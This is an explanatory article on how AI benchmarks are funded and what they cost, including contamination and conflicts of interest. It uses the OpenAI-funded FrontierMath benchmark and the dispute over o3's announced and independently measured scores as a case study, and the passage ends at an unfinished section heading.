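# Who pays for AI benchmarks: funding costly tests without losing public trust

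## Benchmarks, their sponsors and conflicts of interest

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks can be school arithmetic, fixing faults in real software, or chemistry questions that most chemists can't answer. Labs, the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish benchmark scores with most of their releases. Customers, journalists and regulators rely on those scores because few of them can test a model properly themselves.

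Good benchmarks are expensive to build, and the labs have the most money to spend on them. A sponsor is anyone who funds a benchmark or an evaluation, or who gives it in-kind support such as free model use, computing credits or early access to an unreleased model. When the sponsor is also the tested company, meaning the lab whose model the benchmark scores, readers have reason to ask what the sponsor got in return.

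### How a score comes about

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, divides a benchmark into a test dataset and a metric. The dataset pairs each input with the desired output, or "ground truth". The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, usually a single number. People decide on the dataset and metric in advance, and an automated benchmark then runs without human involvement.

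SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, is a good example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each of its 500 problems is based on a bug that a programmer has already fixed in an open-source Python project. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen are then run on the changed code. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the second checks that nothing else has broken. The model solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

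That number depends on a good deal of human judgment. OpenAI's experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500. Reviewers later rechecked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. Benchmark builders make hundreds of such choices, which most readers of the final score never see.

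### Why the questions have to stay secret

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, mainly because of contamination. Models had been exposed to test material during training, which raises scores without improving ability. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model could do so when given only the problem's identification number. The experiment shows that the models had seen test material, but it doesn't measure how much this raised each model's score.

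A later study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), estimates how much leaked test questions can raise a model's score. Researchers gave 20 benchmarks to four public base models (models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants) and let each one keep writing after it had answered. Some wrote out the next test questions in order, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, and reproduced a typing error from the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last, while models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost about a point and a half each. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE would presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But the researchers counted only word-for-word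 matches, so they will have missed looser forms of leakage.

Public test questions can end up in training data even if no one cheats, because developers gather nearly all the text they can find. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) treats this as close to inevitable at that scale. The same paper cites an experiment in which the accuracy of some popular models dropped by up to 13% on a non-public copy of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

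The usual defence is a held-out set of questions or solutions that the builder keeps from the labs, so that a score on them cannot come from prior exposure. In October 2026 the private firm Artificial Analysis released a version of its widely watched composite score, the Intelligence Index, in which 60% of the test involves private questions or held-out answers. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth. The private material may not fully explain the drop, as Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese labs have not prioritised mathematics and science.

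### Four roles that readers confuse

The benchmark builder writes the questions and the scoring rule. The leaderboard operator runs a public ranking of models by score, and decides which benchmarks count towards it and which versions of a model may appear. The operator also decides whether to allow private testing, in which a lab runs unreleased versions of a model on a benchmark without publishing every result. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests the lab's models, sometimes before release and sometimes without publishing a ranking. Very often the lab runs the benchmark on its own computers and publishes the score in its announcement.

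One organisation may hold several of these roles. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its methods page, lists the firm's own tests alongside tests that outside groups built, such as Terminal-Bench. The firm also had a score ready for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the day Google announced the model, before its release, so it must have had early access. That made it an evaluator as well as an operator and a builder. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* advertises "Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks". The company runs all its own evaluations, publishes a ranking and creates many of its benchmarks.

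The distinction matters because a lab can influence builders, operators and evaluators in different ways. Paying a builder can affect which questions exist and who sees them. An operator can favour a lab without altering any questions, by changing how scores are weighted. An evaluator that offends a lab may lose access to its next model, even if the lab never paid it.

### What a good score is worth

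Google put Carbon's first place on the Intelligence Index in the second sentence of its launch post. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, topped one of the rankings run by the evaluation platform Arena in July 2026. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2026), presented the result among the signs that China was catching up and quoted Arena's chief executive on the importance of the release. Fortune (2025) mentioned Gemini 3's top position on the same platform, then called LMArena, in a story about Wall Street analysts who saw a new leader in the AI race. The rankings clearly reach investors, though it would be a stretch to say that a leaderboard moved share prices.

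Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, write that benchmark winners gain recognition, downloads, citations and the trust of institutions. Labs will pay for these rewards. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to sort general-purpose models by risk, so a score can now have legal consequences too.

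*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best evidence on which benchmarks the labs choose to show. It lists the 231 benchmarks mentioned in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% had an industry affiliation, 39.0% an academic one and 0.4% a government one. The industry share rose to 49.3% among benchmarks that first appeared in 2025, and to 64.5% among those that Western developers chose.

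Developers' choices varied widely, with 63.2% of the benchmarks mentioned by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements. It is a mathematics contest for school students, so the AI field did not pay to create it, and its questions are public. Doubts about quality also seem to have had little effect on developers' choices. In July 2025 reviewers at FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to roughly 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report.

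They also found 36 benchmarks, about one in six, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to score its own model. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own, and more than half of the 36 dated from 2025.

The study behind these figures covers one year, so its claims about a trend rest on benchmark release dates rather than repeated observation. It also leaves out the longer technical documents in which labs report most of their safety tests. Its largest gap on sponsorship is that it classifies benchmark builders by affiliation rather than funding. A professor who builds a benchmark with a lab's grant counts as academic, so the industry share probably understates how far lab money reaches. Builders also have a motive to please labs before anyone discusses payment, because they want people to use their benchmarks and the labs decide which ones appear in announcements.

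### Conflict of interest

People in medicine have debated this kind of motive for decades, and their terms apply well to benchmarks. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, gave the standard definition. As quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), a conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or valid research. The secondary interest is typically money, but it can be promotion, fame or a favour to a friend.

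In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this in a chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. The change from a tendency to a risk makes explicit that a conflict exists whether or not anybody's judgment has been affected. People accused of having a conflict often miss this, and take a description of their situation as a judgment of their character. Most secondary interests are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, and the committee does not assume that money corrupts people more.

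For a benchmark, the primary interest is an accurate comparison of models. The builder's secondary interests include the lab's fee, the next contract and early access to the next model. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that conflicts vary in severity. Influence is more likely when the sum is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. The possible harm is greater when more people depend on the result and when nobody independent reviews it. By these criteria, a multi-year contract for secret questions creates a more serious conflict than a one-off grant for a benchmark with public questions and automatic scoring, which is fairly mild.

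It helps to keep three things apart, because critics and defenders of a sponsored benchmark often talk past each other by mixing them up.

A result is biased when it is actually wrong in somebody's favour. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Branford and Kraft recount. Meta was reporting its own results, with no outside sponsor involved.

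A benchmark has a risk of bias if its set-up could produce a biased score, whether or not it has. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how a reasonable-looking process can create this risk. The reviewers examined problems that OpenAI's own model tended to fail. If the company had fixed only those problems and kept the benchmark, its model would have been the most likely to benefit, even if everyone had acted honestly. OpenAI instead retired the benchmark and published evidence of contamination in its own models and its rivals'.

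An apparent conflict is a situation that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict, whether or not any judgment was affected. The usual example in AI is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded without readers knowing it at first. In medicine, Thompson and the National Academies committee both argue against treating apparent conflicts as a separate category. They say that people judging any conflict cannot see the motives involved, and that calling one a "mere" appearance makes it sound less serious than it is. They also say the category invites accusations from people who don't know the facts. Both objections are fair, so the term should cover only what an informed and reasonable outsider would consider a conflict based on the public record. The term is still useful because a benchmark's builder may have removed most of the risk through safeguards that readers cannot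 see, in which case trust is damaged even if the score is sound.

### The dilemma

Suppose a university group wants to build a hard medical benchmark, and an AI lab offers to pay for it. Public questions will leak into training data, so doctors must write new ones and the group must keep them secret. OpenAI describes privately written tests as resource-intensive and increasingly necessary.

If the group refuses, the benchmark may never exist. Or the lab may build one itself, as labs did for those 36 benchmarks. The lab then chooses the questions, runs the test and announces the score without independent oversight. By Thompson's criteria, that is a worse conflict than the one the group turned down. Thompson allows that accepting a conflict is sometimes necessary to serve the primary interest, and gives an example from medicine in which the only way to get valid results may be to have the scientist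 who holds the patent on a new treatment help design the trial.

If the group accepts the lab's money, it may produce an excellent benchmark that nobody believes. The National Academies committee warns that even valid research may fail to win acceptance when secondary interests are prominent. Benchmarks are unusually vulnerable to this because keeping the questions secret to prevent contamination also stops outsiders from checking them. Readers have to trust the builder, and the lab's funding makes them hesitate. Honest work alone does not solve this, because readers cannot see whether the work was honest.

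Some benchmark builders can find donors or public money. Several companies could also pay into a pooled fund, and a body that none of them controls would spend it. A builder can also take a lab's money on terms that limit what the lab sees and decides. Thompson would count such terms as managing a conflict of interest, and cautions that without sustained and independent oversight, managing a conflict amounts to permitting it.

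## What it costs to build and run a benchmark

The university group that wants a medical benchmark needs a budget before it can decide whose money to take. Complete budgets for existing benchmarks are hard to find. The best figures come from mathematics and software, where several benchmark builders have disclosed some of their costs.

### Writers, reviewers and a human baseline

OpenAI commissioned the 300 computer-checkable mathematics problems at the core of FrontierMath, according to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* by Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that built the test. Epoch AI reportedly advertised fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, which would put the total for 300 problems at $90,000 to $300,000. Some contractors could reportedly also earn a base rate of $2,000 a month.

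Epoch paid much higher fees when it wanted harder problems. In 2025 it added a fourth tier, meant to challenge even academic mathematicians, and offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend in Berkeley when 30 mathematicians tried to finish the set. One of them, Ken Ono, posed what he considered a good PhD-level question, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. The group found ten problems that the model could not solve. The tier began with 50 problems, so if all of them earned the full reward, the fees came to $375,000, more than the highest estimate for the first 300 problems.

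This is partly because few people can write such questions. The writers also had to write questions that the model couldn't answer, even as it kept improving, and since they were paid only when they succeeded, the fee had to cover their failed attempts. Secrecy added some inconvenience. Contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because Epoch feared that ordinary email might end up in a model's training data.

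First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, instead asks researchers for results they have proved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such problems, one of which took its two contributors four to five months of serious work. First Proof did not have to pay for that time, because the contributors were doing the research anyway. It did ask contributors not to take jobs or consulting work with AI companies from March to September 2026, which may have been a sacrifice for some.

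First Proof asks models for full proofs, so people have to mark the answers. It recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 solutions, with two or three referees on each. The referees received what the organisers call modest research funding. Each extra system in a round requires another 20 to 30 reports. A medical benchmark that asked for written diagnoses would have similar costs, with doctors as referees instead of mathematicians.

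Many benchmarks also need a human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same questions. In March 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath's baseline and some further testing (Good Ventures, *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). Epoch AI then held a contest at MIT. Its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, offered $150 per person and a $10,000 prize pool. About forty people took part, so these payments should have come to around $16,000, leaving the rest of the grant for organisation and testing.

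That money paid for a fairly limited human baseline. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams with internet access had four and a half hours to attempt 23 questions. The version of o4-mini that Epoch tested beat the average team but scored below the teams' combined result. A baseline over all 300 questions, with enough time for each, would have cost far more.

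### Staff and software

Renting computers is a minor expense for some projects. First Proof's servers cost less than $35 for the whole second round, not counting the models themselves. The expensive part of the software is the time programmers spend writing the harness, which gives each model its tasks and tools and records what it does. A bug in the harness can make a good model look bad.

Benchmark builders compete with AI labs for researchers and engineers, which raises the cost of a test even when the labs have no involvement in it. FrontierMath's project lead position reportedly paid $200,000 a year. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that does not accept payment from labs for running its evaluations, has told prospective donors that hiring is its main constraint. It describes the pay its candidates could get at a lab as skyrocketing.

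Academic projects reduce their costs partly with free labour. The members of First Proof's editorial board and board of directors take no pay from the donations that AI companies make to it. That works for professors with university salaries and a strong interest in the result, but it would be an unreliable way to staff a test that has to run every month for years.

### What one test costs

Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the cost of testing a model depends mainly on how many tokens it uses. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 produced over 44 million tokens on seven popular benchmarks, about eight times as many as the older GPT-4o, and cost $2,767 to test. Agent benchmarks raise the cost further because the model takes many steps on each task, reading files, running commands and correcting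 its mistakes.

The best public accounts of these costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, a project to test agents under standard conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report running 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. A later analysis, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of HAL's benchmarks at about $800, which a university group could afford.

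Costs vary very widely around these averages. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of $7.80 to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run. The upper figures are maximums, and some rest on assumed prices for computing time. They still matter because the models readers most want tested tend to be expensive. SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars for a single pass, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a related test that includes images costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model.

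Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. In First Proof's second round, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while a system that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built on the same model cost $4,799. Running another academic system on a single geometry problem cost $951, and no entrant made substantial progress on that problem.

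One run is also weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds once may fail the same task on the next run. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight runs. Running HAL's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Researchers found that they could cut the computing for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking, because a small share of the questions accounted for most of the separation between models. For agent benchmarks, the best method that Hugging Face cites saves only a factor of two to three and a half, because each remaining task is still a long run. *EarlyEval* aims to save computing by predicting the outcome of a run before it ends. Sharing full records would also reduce costs,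 since labs, academics and auditors now often pay separately for overlapping tests.

### Correcting the questions

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the new version to 12 June and puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

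Expert mathematicians had written and vetted this test, at prices well above what most benchmark builders could pay. OpenAI's reviewers had also found serious faults in many of the SWE-bench Verified problems they rechecked. Builders should probably expect errors on this scale in very hard questions and budget for finding them.

Epoch's notices don't give the cost of the audit, but a rough calculation shows that it could be substantial. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. If checking each of the original 350 problems took four hours at $100 an hour (both numbers are illustrative), the reviewers' time would cost $140,000, twice the grant for the human baseline.

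Upkeep is hard to fund because it earns little credit. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets lower status than work on models. They also warn that benchmarks stagnate when interest fades, while people keep citing the scores.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of unsolved problems with programs, called verifiers, that can check a proposed solution. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers would have missed too many correct solutions. Epoch says that its main cost is paying mathematicians, and that anyone can buy access to the verifiers to help fund the benchmark's expansion. So far the only buyer is OpenAI, whose models the benchmark is meant to test. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, also supports the project.

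### The cost per year

A simple formula puts these items together:

**Yearly cost = (questions × pay per question + fixed costs) ÷ useful life in years + models tested per year × cost per run**

Fixed costs include staff, software, the human baseline and an allowance for corrections. A benchmark's useful life is how long it can still separate good models from better ones.

A benchmark with 300 questions at $1,000 each and fixed costs of $600,000 would cost $900,000 to build. Testing 40 models a year at $5,000 per run would cost another $200,000 a year. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. The fixed costs would cover only three people's salaries for a year, at the rate reportedly advertised for FrontierMath's lead. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

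| Illustrative case | Building cost per year | Running cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-year life | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| One-year life | $900,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| One-year life, $7,500 per question | $2,850,000 | $200,000 | $3,050,000 |
| One-year life, eight runs per model | $900,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,500,000 |

Shortening a benchmark's life from three years to one more than doubles its yearly cost, even with no increase in fees. These sums are small for an AI lab. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so the first case comes to at most 1% of that. But few university departments could afford half a million dollars a year.

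### Why benchmarks wear out sooner

FrontierMath was an expensive test, and AI models nearly solved it within two years. In late 2024 the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the top score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% during 2025, but notes that OpenAI's o3 had already raised the starting figure to 24%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year, and had expected faster progress than most. The corrections in June make the early and late scores hard to compare exactly, but they don't change the overall trend much.

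Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. FrontierMath reached that point in about two years. A benchmark also can't rank models if it is so hard that they all score near zero. It is useful only between these two stages, and faster progress shortens that period. The builder then has to write harder questions, which need rarer experts, and may have less time to use them. In the formula, pay per question rises while useful life falls, and their effects on cost multiply.

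Epoch's next test avoids part of this cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced it on 1 September as a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Mathematicians had already posed the problems, so Epoch didn't have to buy them or keep the answers secret. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so Epoch doesn't need a panel of referees. Someone still had to choose the problems from 652 candidates and translate them into Lean.

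When a benchmark uses open problems, the expense shifts from building the test to running it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs with a budget of $300 for each of 68 problems, which allows up to $20,400 per AI and $102,000 for all five. GPT-6 Astra, the only AI they name, scored 3%, or about two problems. At the full budget, testing 40 models a year would cost $816,000. This benchmark can also run out, because problems stop being open once they are solved.

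Another answer, proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, is to retire a fixed share of the questions in every round, replace them, and release some for research. If the illustrative benchmark replaced a quarter of its 300 questions every three months, it would spend $300,000 a year on new ones at $1,000 each. That is as much as buying a whole new set annually, but the builder could keep its staff and software and spread their cost over a longer period.

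First Proof published batches of ten new problems each in February, June and October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, advises against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the grading rules changed. New questions guard against leaks and saturation, but a builder who wants to show progress over time must also work to make the rounds comparable.

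### What a lab can supply besides money

An outside builder with plenty of cash can buy questions, referees and ordinary model use, but money alone won't get it access to a model that a lab hasn't released. First Proof tested only systems available to the public, so that readers could in principle use them. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that in the February pilot, companies' internal efforts far outperformed their public models. A benchmark limited to public models can therefore miss the strongest systems, and one that wants to publish a score on release day needs the lab's cooperation beforehand.

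Builders may also need a lab's promise not to keep copies of their questions. Before the test, First Proof's contributors tried their problems on existing models through a service under which the model's provider keeps no copy of what they type. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they screened the problems without it. None of the models used in screening solved any of the final ten problems, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five right in the test itself.

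Labs can also offer free use of their models on a scale that few donors would match. METR, which gets free access from labs, keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, with little regard for the expense. Free use costs a lab less than it saves the evaluator, because the lab gives up computing time while the evaluator avoids paying the list price. In the illustrative case with eight runs per model, free use would cut $1.6 million from a yearly cost of $2.5 million without the labs paying the builder anything.

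## The FrontierMath contract and what followed

The first funding for FrontierMath came from Nat Friedman, a technology investor, who paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. In its account of the deal, Epoch doesn't say who else it asked, why they didn't pay, or how much OpenAI paid. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of the nonprofit's donors and clients, gives dollar amounts for almost every donation but none for the work that companies commission.

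### The terms

Epoch has described the contract but not published its text. By that description, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch reasonably calls this typical of commissioned work, but it is unusual that the owner's own models take the test.

OpenAI can see the problems and solutions for all of FrontierMath except 50 problems that Epoch set aside, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. OpenAI owns those 50 too. Epoch was still finalising them in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its best-known score on the benchmark.

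The contract lets Epoch test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, so OpenAI has no veto over scores. This is probably the contract's most important protection.

Epoch can't share the questions or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't run the test themselves while developing a model, but they can learn their scores from Epoch.

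Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly name the company as its sponsor. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying for the work.

OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, as Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, says in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). Outsiders therefore had no written version to read, and it isn't clear how Epoch could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

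Together, these terms gave one lab the questions and most of the answers while its competitors had neither, and the naming clause kept readers from finding out. Most of the terms are easy to defend individually. For example, restricting who sees the questions protects them from contamination.

### What Epoch disclosed, and when

Epoch published the FrontierMath paper in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose the sponsorship, but OpenAI had not given it. The benchmark's selling point was that its problems were new and unpublished, and many readers took this to mean that no AI company had them.

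On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that it had solved a record 25.2% of FrontierMath. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI gave Epoch permission to disclose its support, and Epoch updated its paper on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the footnote that Epoch added: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not learn from the footnote that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and held most of the solutions. OpenAI had also controlled when Epoch could disclose its support.

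The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. According to The Decoder's summary of the complaint, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and they still did not know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Their nondisclosure agreements covered only the problems. Most reportedly believed that their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it.

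That account may be slightly too sweeping. Besiroglu replied that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was funding the work, though not systematically and without naming the lab. One contributor wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a later LessWrong post, that they had guessed from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and were later glad they had stayed. Others might have withdrawn, but those who weren't told about the funding had no proper chance to make that decision.

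Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. At first he largely blamed the contract for the silence. Later in January, Epoch conceded in a fuller clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So OpenAI was responsible for keeping its name out of the November paper, but Epoch alone was responsible for many contributors not knowing that any lab was involved.

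Epoch also acknowledged that it should have explained OpenAI's ownership and access in December, when it announced the partnership. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both without being asked. It began contacting existing contributors individually.

### The reaction

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and made the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly, which the company had not answered when Meyer's article appeared. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer was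 among those who objected to OpenAI's privileged access.

Many of the critics didn't think OpenAI had cheated by training on the answers. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* considers this unlikely, because a hard test is worth more to a lab if the model hasn't memorised it. The post's concern is that a lab can still benefit by using the test to check which of its methods work. One commenter replied that OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians and lost only a little time. That seems right about the speed of OpenAI's research, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare OpenAI's score with Google's.

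The post also complains that OpenAI did not say which problems o3 had solved. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at the level of olympiad contests for school students, half were harder, and the last quarter could take an expert weeks. A score of 25% could have come entirely from the easiest tier, though it apparently didn't. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, estimated that about 40% of the problems models had solved so far came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest.

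Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. In conflict-of-interest terms, the benchmark had a risk of bias, but nobody had shown that the score was biased. Readers had lost some trust in it anyway, and the contributors had a grievance whether or not the score was right.

### Why o3 scored lower in Epoch's test

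OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result within days. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the model solved about 10% of the problems, well under half the share OpenAI had announced.

Epoch AI had not been involved in OpenAI's test, so its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which documents its methods for the original version of the benchmark, could only suggest explanations. OpenAI might have used a better harness, which Epoch calls a scaffold, or more test-time compute, which is the computing a model does while it works on an answer. Or the difference might have come from the problems, because OpenAI tested its model on an early set of 180 and Epoch used a later set of 290.

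The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed this to the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles and had scored o3 for OpenAI's December launch. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and it could not use as much computing as the December version. The December version had scored 76% on the foundation's first set of puzzles, or 88% without the limits on computing. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

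This is useful evidence because OpenAI had not commissioned those puzzles, and its model's score fell on them as well. But part of the drop may reflect less training on that type of puzzle, because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released version on it directly.

There is good evidence that the amount of computing mattered too. When OpenAI presented o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI also published a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch's April result. Epoch's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models increasingly exceeded the old one.

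A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. When OpenAI announced it, the company reported that the model had solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, using high reasoning effort and a Python tool, but called the numbers provisional. Glazer said Epoch's own result was 11%. He had seen the records of the high-scoring run and said they were extremely long, and that the model caught many of its own errors before settling on an answer. This suggests the gap came from more computing rather than a later change to the product.

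The different set of problems can't explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 10% on Epoch's 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Epoch had also made ten problems public and left them out of its test. Even if all 39 of these problems were among OpenAI's 180, and o3 would have solved all ten public ones, its score on the 180 would be about 22%, still below 25.2%. Any realistic estimate of how many were among the 180 would give a much lower score. This rough calculation assumes that Epoch kept the original 180 problems in its later set.

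The model people could use in April was much weaker on these problems than the one OpenAI had advertised in December. OpenAI had disclosed the lower score and mentioned the heavy computing, so it would be unfair to say it lied. But Chen had compared o3's best result with scores of under 2% for the models then on the market, and viewers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than from using more computing on each answer.

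The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. A model that had memorised them could repeat them with little computing, yet o3 scored only about 10% at the lower compute setting in December. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but it does little to rule out subtler uses of the problems. Epoch's April test couldn't settle the matter either, because Epoch tested a different model from the one Glazer had wanted to check.

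OpenAI might well have announced a similar headline figure if somebody else had paid for FrontierMath. There is also a reasonable case for letting labs run tests themselves, because they know best how to get good results from their models and can afford far more computing than a nonprofit can. The contract mattered because it gave OpenAI the problems and solutions. OpenAI could therefore run the test itself, choose its own settings and publish a score that Epoch had not checked, whereas Google would have had to ask Epoch to run the test.

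### Changes to FrontierMath's terms

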